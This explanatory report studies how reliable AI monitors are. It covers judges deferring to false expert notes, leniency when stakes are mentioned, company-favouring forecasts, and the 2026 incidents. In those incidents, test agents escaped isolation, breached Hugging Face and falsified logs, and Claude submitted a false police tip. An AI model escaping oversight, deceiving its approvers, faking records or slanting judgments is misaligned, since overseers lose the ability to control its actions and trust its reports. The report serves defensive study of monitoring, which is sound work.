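But the advice did not make people's choices more extreme. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted the reverse. The choices probably converged because the chatbot still supplied useful facts and because people who expect flattery allow for it. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people's choices converged less but did not diverge.

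An official could make the same allowance for a monitor known for mild wording, but this works only if the report contains the important facts. If the monitor leaves out that customers at other banks have the same complaint, the official cannot recover that fact by assuming the problem is worse than described.

### An expert's opinion against the evidence

A monitor that can check the evidence itself should be harder to sway. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving 200 rows of data into a new database. The judges could read the agent's full record, run code and query the database. Each judge first assessed a case three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and ran the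 judge three more times.

The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. A weaker note, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, still led them to reverse about one in ten. In between 67% and 75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then sided with the expert anyway. Those two judges also deferred to the expert more often in cases they had investigated for longer, though those cases may have been harder.

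Deferring to an expert is often sensible, because a real expert's verdict is evidence. The experiment made the expert wrong whenever the judge was right, so it measures how much damage a mistaken expert can do, not how often experts are mistaken. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but also prevented some helpful corrections.

In the payment crisis, a bank manager might read the first few complaints, decide they are ordinary disputes and add a note to the file. The complaints monitor would then receive the manager's opinion along with the evidence. Giving the monitor access to more logs might not help, since the Claude judges in the experiment often reached the right answer before switching to a wrong one.

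### When a harsh verdict has consequences

A monitor may soften its verdict even if nobody has expressed an opinion. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges become more lenient when they know what their verdicts will lead to. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 answers, which ranged from safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The first set mentioned no consequences. The second said that low scores would lead to the model under review being retrained, the third that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, and the fourth that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

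When the instructions mentioned release to millions of users, one judge's detection of borderline harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, the largest drop on the two safety tests. Such a mention ought to make a careful judge stricter. The threat of permanent shutdown lowered the same judge's detection rate by only 2.3 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes may trigger a trained habit of avoiding conflict, but their experiment does not test this explanation.

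The effects elsewhere were much smaller. The paper gives average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety tests, but its detailed tables imply averages of about 0.3 to 2.6. Across the tables' 72 combinations of judge, test, type of answer and consequence, verdicts became more lenient in well over half, became stricter in 16 and did not change in the rest. On the other safety test, the judge with the worst result became slightly stricter on borderline answers when its instructions mentioned release. No judge's detection rate for openly harmful answers fell by more than 5.3 points.

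Some judges also raised fewer false alarms when the instructions mentioned consequences. On one test, one judge's false alarm rate fell from 10% of safe answers under neutral instructions to 7.3%. Mentioning consequences therefore acted somewhat like raising the alarm threshold. Most of the additional unsafe answers the judges missed were borderline, as early signs of a crisis usually are.

Gupta and colleagues used three judges, all older models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They did not test leading commercial models or specialised safety classifiers, so the size of the effect in the strongest monitors of late 2026 is unknown.

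The researchers also searched the written reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1 judge, which had the worst result, for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. The search used a list of keywords, so it could have missed indirect references. The list also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in any reasoning about harmful answers, so a count of zero raises some doubt about whether the search worked. If the finding is right, an official could read a monitor's full reasoning and see no sign of what had softened the verdict.

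### Forecasts that depend on the company named

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) defines value leakage as a model's own values influencing its answer against the user's wishes. The researchers asked models a question that a crisis monitor might well have to answer, which was how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop in the next five years, meaning that the AI market would crash. The user also mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. The choice of company should not affect the answer, because the question is about the whole market.

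The researchers collected 1,000 answers for each company and each of three wordings. The table shows how a model's average forecast of a crash changed when the user named its own developer rather than one of the other five companies.

| Model | Developer | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 6.5 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 3.2 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.3 points lower |
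| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | No bias found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | About 1.2 points higher |

Sycophancy does not explain these differences, because the user hopes the market will hold up whichever company they name. Some models may have reasonably mistaken the question for one about the named company's prospects, but a second test makes that less likely. The user quoted a tweet that criticised LLMs and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely it was that any company would use LLMs to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks) by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the tweet tagged Anthropic. The GPT models again showed no bias, and Gemini's estimate was about 3.9 points lower when the tweet tagged Google.

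In the market question, the Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the forecast. In the tweet question, they mostly did not mention it.

A model can also slant an answer by selecting evidence. In another test, a user was choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asked for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful in 50% of answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Even if each citation was accurate, users in the two cases would get different pictures of the research. A monitor that chooses which complaints to quote could mislead an official in the same way.

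These biases are small, but they matter when a forecast is close to the threshold for an alarm. If a monitor raises an alarm at a 20% chance of a crash, a bias of 6.5 points could prevent the alarm by lowering a 24% forecast to 17.5%. An outside auditor with no stake in Anthropic could introduce such a bias by using Claude to assess the company.

The results do not give a fair ranking of developers, because Betley and colleagues tried out most of their tests on Claude first, which may make Claude look worse than its rivals. A model that shows no bias may be good at setting its preferences aside, or it may have no preference on that question. The researchers also looked for models that deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities because of their values, and found none.

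### Inflated estimates for AI

Models may favour AI as a field as well as particular companies. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries for real American jobs. The models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 11.03% on average, compared with 3.51% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Replacing only the job title with an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.17%, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid just 2.66% more.

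The models also estimated how many degrees and other qualifications university programmes had awarded. They overestimated the number for AI programmes by 28.47% more than for other computing programmes. Many of the programmes were new or tiny, and about a third had awarded nothing that year. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap was 14.57%.

The title experiment shows that an AI label alone can change a number that should depend on other facts. But high salary estimates do not show that a model would underestimate harm. A model that exaggerates AI's importance might even overestimate how many customers a faulty payment agent could affect. A regulator could test whether the label changes a monitor's severity ratings by describing the same payment fault twice, once as the work of an AI agent and once as a bug in ordinary banking software.

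### Evidence that models also exaggerate danger

The evidence does not suggest that AI monitors have a general tendency to reassure, which operators could correct by raising every severity rating. In four of the five sets of tasks in the experiment with the expert's note, a false claim that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim that it had succeeded. Brown and colleagues found the opposite only for software repairs, where the agents' work came with test results that a judge could check. A nervous manager's note could therefore cause a false alarm at least as easily as a complacent manager's note could cause a monitor to miss a danger.

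Lu and Zhang's small forecasting models also tended to treat any coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen. A monitor that did the same would overestimate the risk of any crisis in the news.

Training can make a monitor more lenient in some ways and more cautious in others. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to social surveys with those of real people. The models' answers leaned slightly towards kindness and social approval, a tendency that might soften a monitor's report about a company. But they also leaned towards avoiding harm, which might make a monitor more cautious. Answering surveys is very different from reporting incidents, so perhaps neither effect carries over.

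None of these experiments asked a model to rate the severity of real AI incidents while an official or manager pressed for a low rating. The experiment with the expert's note comes closest, but it used agents' routine tasks, and the note contained a claim about the facts rather than a wish for a particular finding. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take past cases from a public incident database, add a message from a worried minister or a bank's manager to some copies, and compare the model's ratings with and without the message. They would also need experts' ratings to tell whether the pressure made the model less accurate or corrected an exaggeration.

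### Hiding opinions, stakes and names

The simplest remedy is to keep biasing information away from the monitor. An official can ask what the complaints have in common without mentioning a glitch, and can add an opinion after the monitor has filed its rating. The monitor's instructions should describe what happened, including how many tenants have lost their rent money, because that determines the severity. They should leave out what a severe rating would lead to, such as stopping payments at every bank. A person or a separate system can weigh those consequences afterwards.

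Names are harder to hide, and telling a model to ignore them may not be enough. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. The agents favoured answers attributed to more capable models and, in some cases, to models from their own developer. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An operator can also delete the names before the monitor opens the file.

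A regulator could replace each bank and vendor with a code, such as Bank A or Vendor 3, and use the same code in every record. The monitor could still detect that one vendor's agents were involved at several banks, and the regulator's staff could restore the names once they had the rating. This works better for logs than for news, because a model may identify a famous company from the details of a story even without its name, and removing every clue could also remove facts that matter.

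The operator can check for remaining bias by running the monitor on copies of a file with the names swapped. One pair of answers proves little, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 3-point bias reliably takes about 175 runs of each version. The files should also look like ordinary work, because a monitor that is biased in daily use could pass an obvious test. In a separate test of moral bias, Betley and colleagues told models that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and the bias fell in almost every model and nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7.

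### Setting the alarm rule in advance

Operators should also decide what counts as an alarm before the monitor reads the evidence. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities, and compared the choices with preferences the models had stated separately. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between choices and stated preferences was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could read a clock and use the digits as a source of randomness, and to 0.14 when it could flip a virtual coin.

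The clock would have worked as well as the coin if the models had decided beforehand that an even last digit meant the first activity. Instead, they often read the time first and then chose the rule, which let them reach the result they preferred. A coin leaves less room for this because it has an obvious rule, with heads for the first option and tails for the second.

A monitor that reads the complaints before deciding how many would be serious has the same freedom. A regulator could instead write the rule in advance, for example that 30 complaints about missing payments at each of three banks within a day trigger an alarm. The model would sort the complaints, and an ordinary program would count them and apply the rule. The model could still missort some complaints, but people can check a sample of its sorting decisions more easily than an overall judgment of severity.

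A fixed rule will miss dangers that nobody foresaw. The regulator can let the model raise extra alarms on its own judgment, but not cancel alarms the rule has triggered. The extra alarms will add to the officials' workload, so the regulator may need to limit them, perhaps by having the model rank them and sending only the top few to a person each day.

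## Who noticed the AI incidents of 2026, and whether people stay alert

People usually read an AI monitor's alarms, check some of what it cleared, and decide what to do. Several incidents in 2026 tested how well this works. None spread widely enough to count as an AI-caused crisis, but in each one somebody had to notice that an AI system had done something its developer had not intended.

| Incident | First to notice | When the developer understood |
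|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, using AI-assisted detection | 20 July, nine days after the breach began |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems, April–July | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's announcement | Late July, up to about three months later |
| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip, 18 July | Anthropic, after a spam filter had removed the tip | By 7 October, up to 81 days later |

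### Three alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. But many of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and learned from each other how to get out. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

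OpenAI's monitoring had detected trouble two weeks earlier, on 27 June, when a security tool reported unusual scanning of the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a shared software store as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity then overloaded the store, and on 5 July a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the store, blocked the routes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access the next day.

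OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see why it mattered. The staff who answered the first alert had already identified the board, so the information was lost between them and their managers.

The third alert came on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face breach had ended, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them. By then, the FBI also knew about the breach, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent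 for days, sources say* (2026).

OpenAI's monitors missed the breach but gave two correct warnings before it. On 27 June people investigated a true alarm, described the situation accurately and made the wrong decision. OpenAI does not explain the decision. The scanning may have looked like part of the exercise, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

### The victim's monitor worked

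Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the first detection. The company uses language models to sort through its security records, and a combination of signals the models picked out revealed the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would normally have taken days.

This is a success for AI monitoring, and one we would expect from the earlier sections, because Hugging Face's monitor had advantages that OpenAI's lacked. It read different records than OpenAI's tools did, and its operator had a strong reason to want an intruder found. But the breach took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people had reacted more slowly than the software.

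The analysis also showed that commercial models may refuse to examine evidence of an attack. Hugging Face first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. An operator whose monitor depends on a commercial model could face the same refusal during a crisis, so it should test beforehand whether the model will analyse the worst material it may receive.

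### Would a better monitor have prevented it?

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its internal coding agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before acting. But it mostly did not use them on research tests, so the agents most likely to cause trouble had no such monitor. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

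That may well be true, but OpenAI studied the incident and then refined its methods for recognising this behaviour, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident. An alert would not have been enough by itself either, since the June alert also reached people in time. OpenAI's new procedure may matter more. Responders are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The scanning on 27 June was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the test. The rule suits research better than payments, because pausing a test loses only some time and money.

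A monitor that reads logs also needs logs that the watched system cannot change. The agents tried to falsify their own records, mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, such as one command shown in place of another, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two accounts may refer to different sets of records. Either way, the operator should find out which records an agent can alter before relying on a monitor that reads them.

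### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, according to Fortune (2026). The search found three cases of unauthorised access, and a fourth emerged later. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in AIM, dates the three to between April and July, so evidence of the earliest had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months before anyone looked for it. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done.

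One outside system did react at the time. A public software library's security system automatically removed a harmful package that Claude had uploaded (Virtualization Review, 2026). But removing a suspicious package does not reveal that an AI model uploaded it. AIM could not have given a warning either, because there was no news to read until Anthropic's announcement on 30 July.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, which it considered less severe. Claude had used basic software flaws to run commands on other organisations' sites, submitted forms it should not have, and got round restrictions on public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

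In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A spam filter removed the message before any detective saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

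The spam filter prevented harm, but it also removed the only clue the police had. Even a detective who read the message would have had little reason to suspect an AI company, since crank tips are common and this one gave no name. Only Anthropic's records could connect it to Claude and to similar behaviour on other sites. Each bank in the payment crisis has the same problem, with only its own forty complaints to go on. A safeguard that handles individual cases should count them and pass the count to someone who can compare it with others.

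### How the public found out

According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents breached. This happened even though several jurisdictions already require developers to report incidents.

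Reuters reported another incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed it only after that report, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. If the employees' account is right, the people who noticed the incident were not free to warn anyone outside the company.

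A more troubling case for anyone who relies on human checks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, the institute tested Anthropic and OpenAI models with lowered safeguards and found that, during an unsanctioned task, they had used deception to pressure the person whose approval was meant to serve as a check. The institute said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. It found no evidence of harm outside the test.

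The reporting rules covered little of this. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines largely as those involving death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. Thousands of misdirected rent payments might not meet it either, and the law applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to banks that use them. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities about the breach. But according to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

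GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses and incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. This would have covered the June and July alerts at OpenAI. However, a company that searches its logs thoroughly will have more to report than one that never looks, and may seem more dangerous as a result. To address this, GovAI proposes testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It also wants the law to specify which records developers must keep, because investigators cannot examine deleted logs.

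### Why the record cannot give a detection rate

Outsiders noticed the best-known incident first, and Anthropic found its own only by searching old records. Published incidents are mostly ones that monitors failed to stop, because a company may see no reason to announce an escape attempt that a monitor stopped after two minutes. These cases therefore don't show that AI monitors rarely work. Incidents that nobody noticed also go unpublished, which has the opposite effect of making monitors look better than they are.

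The invented figures below show how two very different monitors could produce the same public record.

| | Good monitor | Poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Total incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped early by the monitor | 900 | 300 |
| Missed, but found later by people | 60 | 100 |
| Never found | 40 | 600 |
| Published after an early stop | 18 (2%) | 30 (10%) |
| Published after people found them | 48 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
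| Monitor's share of published incidents | 27% | 27% |

The first monitor catches 90% of incidents and the second 30%, but a reader of the public record would see 27% for both. More incidents of the same kind would not help tell them apart. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These cases show that such behaviour recurs, but calculating a detection rate would also require the cases that companies handled quietly and those that everyone missed. Reports of near misses could supply many of the quietly handled cases, but the missed ones can only be estimated from samples of unflagged records.

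Staff at OpenAI dismissed a true alarm, and Anthropic had evidence that nobody read for months. Even without a detection rate, these incidents show that warnings can fail in both ways at well-funded companies with expert staff.

### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less carefully than its error rate warrants, usually because it has often been right. A related problem, automation bias, means following a system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. OpenAI's decision on 27 June is not a clear example of either, because staff investigated. Complacency is more of a danger for an official who reads an important summary after two hundred uneventful ones.

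In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers were supposed to step in when the system failed. They noticed only about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the system caught nearly all of its failures.

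Combining steady good performance with a busy supervisor is therefore risky, and a successful AI monitor will tend to produce both, because its operator will trust it and give the staff other work.

Rare events are easier to miss even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling airport baggage screening (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A crisis that begins on one day in a thousand is rarer still, but an official has far longer to think about a report than a screener has to look at a bag.

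### Doctors after AI, and doctors with AI

Some of the best recent evidence on experts who work with AI comes from medicine, where two large studies seem at first to conflict.

The less encouraging study comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared the non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

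The researchers suggest that doctors who had become used to AI were less attentive without it. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and other things changed between the two. The number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had earlier achieved without it. AI usually raises detection, so something besides lost skill, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients, probably explains part of the fall.

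The Swedish trial was randomised and much larger, with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography*. For half the women, two radiologists read each set of breast X-rays, which is standard practice in Europe. For the other half, AI first scored the risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk X-rays and two read the highest-risk ones, with AI marking suspicious areas.

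Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. An earlier analysis found that AI had also cut the number of readings by 44%. The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared before the next screening:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

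Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced years later, and some might never have caused harm. Even so, the trial is good evidence that, with AI, experts can do less reading and detect at least as much.

The results are compatible because the Polish study measured how well doctors performed when AI was taken away, while the Swedish trial measured how well doctors and AI performed together. A team can improve while its human members get worse at working alone. Nobody may notice the loss until the AI fails or is unavailable, which could happen during a crisis if the AI's job is to monitor for one.

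In the Swedish arrangement, AI decided how many radiologists would look at each image, but at least one always did, so a person could still catch a cancer that AI had rated as low-risk. The radiologists also saw real cancers regularly, and biopsies later showed whether they had been right. An official who watches for AI-caused crises may wait years for a real one and get little feedback in the meantime.

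People can be misled by bad advice even when they read the original image themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of cases correctly when the supposed AI was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's would probably help.

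### An official who reads only the summary

An official who sees only an AI monitor's reports has much less to work with than a Swedish radiologist. Let s be the share of crises that the monitor flags, a the share of those flags that the official acts on, and h the share of the monitor's misses that the official catches independently. Together they catch:

s × a + (1 − s) × h

Suppose the monitor flags 80% of crises and the official acts on 95% of those flags. If the official also reads the original records and catches half of what the monitor missed, the two together catch 86% of crises. If the official reads only the monitor's reports, they catch 76%, less than the 80% the monitor flagged. Such an official can filter out false alarms but can only add to the misses, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Complacent officials catch fewer of the monitor's misses even when they have access to the records,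 because they stop opening them.

A summary can also mislead someone who reads it attentively. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach for METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI analysts, which they describe as often unreliable. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had described the change as something innocuous. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the summary substantially misleading. A second AI analyst suggested the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, which had played a small part in the breach.

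If METR's investigators had seen only the two AI accounts, both reassuring, they would have had no reason to doubt them. In the payment crisis, an official could spend the first half hour of each day reading thirty complaints, chosen at random from all the banks, and write down anything odd before opening the monitor's report. If a tenth of the day's complaints were about missing rent, the official would probably see about three of them, from different banks, before reading that they were "isolated payment errors". Thirty complaints are too few to catch a small problem reliably.

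## Testing monitors and combining them with other warning channels

A bank can learn how often its monitors miss incidents by running seeded tests, which place staged incidents in a monitor's input to see whether the monitor reports them. Real crises are too rare to provide this information.

### Staging an incident

In the payment example, the testers could copy a day of real records and change the receiving account on 1% of the rent payments. They would also have to change everything else the fault would affect, so that the agents' logs show the payments as completed, the landlords' accounts lack the money, and forty complaints about missing rent arrive among the day's other messages. If the testers changed only the logs, a check of landlords' accounts would find nothing wrong and get an undeserved bad score.

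Before the test, testers write down what counts as detection, such as an alert about misdirected payments that reaches a named official within two hours. They then run every warning channel, including simple programs and the people who answer the phones, on the same staged day. They also run the channels on unaltered days to count false alarms. The staged days should look ordinary, because some models behave differently when their input looks like a test.

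The testers need to record which incidents the channels miss in common, as well as each channel's own score. Suppose the log monitor and the complaints monitor each miss 30 of 300 staged incidents. If their misses were independent, they would have about 3 in common. If they have 14 in common, the correlation between their misses (phi) is about 0.41. Each monitor catches 90% of the incidents in either case, but in the second case the complaints monitor also misses nearly half of the incidents that the log monitor misses.

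Zhou and Lin tested their AI judges in this way, with every judge reading every planted falsehood. A panel failed if the average correlation between its judges' misses exceeded 0.15, unanimous misses were more than 1.5 times as common as independence would predict, and chance was unlikely to explain the result. They chose these limits using one kind of falsehood and kept them fixed for all the others. A bank should also set its limits before it sees any results.

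Staged tests can also show what information helps a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes a set of tests for monitors of AI agents and finds that monitors do better when they can read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose two channels both miss a share p of incidents. The chance that n separate tests produce no joint miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

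(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and advised using it only for n above 30. With no joint miss in 300 tests, a bank can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%. The same confidence in a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no joint miss.

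Even good channels will often have a joint miss during testing. Two independent channels that each detect 90% of incidents will jointly miss 1%, so they would get through 300 tests without a joint miss only about one time in twenty. The upper bound on the joint miss rate rises to about 4.7/n after one joint miss in n tests, and to 6.3/n after two. A bank that wants to show a joint miss rate below 1% therefore needs better channels or a third one. Three independent channels of this quality would jointly miss one incident in a thousand, and would get through 300 tests without a joint miss about three times in four.

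The tests also have to differ from one another. If the testers write ten scenarios and make 30 versions of each by changing names and amounts, a monitor that misses one version will probably miss others. The formula for the effective number of monitors gives a rough correction. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19, independent tests. Finding no joint misses would then support only the claim that the joint miss rate is below about 14%.

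### When a passing score goes out of date

The 3/n bound applies only to incidents like the ones in the test, and a monitor that passes can accept far more false claims of other kinds. Zhou and Lin tested a panel of three small models on false claims that contradicted themselves. The panel passed in all ten trials, and its majority vote accepted only 1.3% of these claims. They then gradually replaced the claims with other kinds of falsehood. After the full replacement, the majority accepted 42.9% of claims with altered numbers, 19.8% of false scientific claims and 11.1% of claims with altered names.

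Retesting the panel on 95 true and 95 false claims could reveal the change, but not always early. The panel failed the retest in nine of ten trials when a tenth of the false claims had altered numbers, but in only three of ten when a tenth had altered names. When half had altered names, it still passed in four of ten.

Monitors also need retesting after they are improved. Giving the judges trusted references eliminated their errors on altered numbers and names, but it raised the share of self-contradictory claims they accepted from 1.3% to 13.8%, perhaps because they compared each claim with its reference instead of checking its logic.

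A bank can get some idea of how well its monitors would handle an unfamiliar crisis by testing them on a kind of incident that wasn't used to develop them. For example, its engineers could adjust the monitors using only misdirected payments, then test them on agents that wrongly close accounts. If the monitors score much lower on the new incidents, the bank should be wary of relying on its other test results. Outsiders should write some of the test incidents, because the bank's engineers will mostly write ones they have already thought of. Having an LLM write them all would be risky, since it might leave out the same cases that an LLM-based monitor overlooks.

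### Acting on both alarms or on either

Once a bank has measured how accurate each warning channel is, it has to decide how to combine their alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 days are dangerous, and that each of two independent channels detects the danger on 90% of those days and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. The table shows the expected results.

| When the official acts | Dangers detected | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
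|---|---|---|---|
| One channel raises an alarm (no second channel) | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Both channels raise an alarm | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Either channel raises an alarm | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |

Waiting for both channels to raise an alarm makes alarms far more trustworthy but misses nearly a fifth of the dangers. Acting on an alarm from either channel detects almost all of them, but produces about seven false alarms a year instead of the four from one channel. Seven is easily manageable for an official who only has to make some phone calls, but too many for one whose only response is to halt payments across the country.

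Public health researchers have used both rules in surveys that tested people's blood for antibodies to estimate how many had been infected with COVID-19. A nationwide survey in Slovenia counted people as positive only if two tests agreed, whereas a survey in Santiago, Chile, accepted a positive result from any of four tests (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*).

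Correlated errors change these results. The next table assumes that the channels' misses and their false alarms have the same correlation (phi).

| Phi | Both: dangers detected | Both: alarms that are right | Either: dangers detected | Either: false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 89% | 99% | 7.3 |
| 0.4 | 85% | 17% | 95% | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 87% | 11% | 93% | 4.7 |

Correlated misses make the "either" rule detect fewer dangers. They slightly help the "both" rule, because channels that miss the same dangers also detect the same ones, but correlated false alarms remove most of that rule's benefit. At a phi of 0.4, which is about the average for AI judges from different companies, an alarm from both channels is right only 17% of the time. If many landlords changed banks after a merger, two AI monitors might both mistake the new account numbers for a fault, and an official who treated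 their agreement as near-proof would halt legitimate payments.

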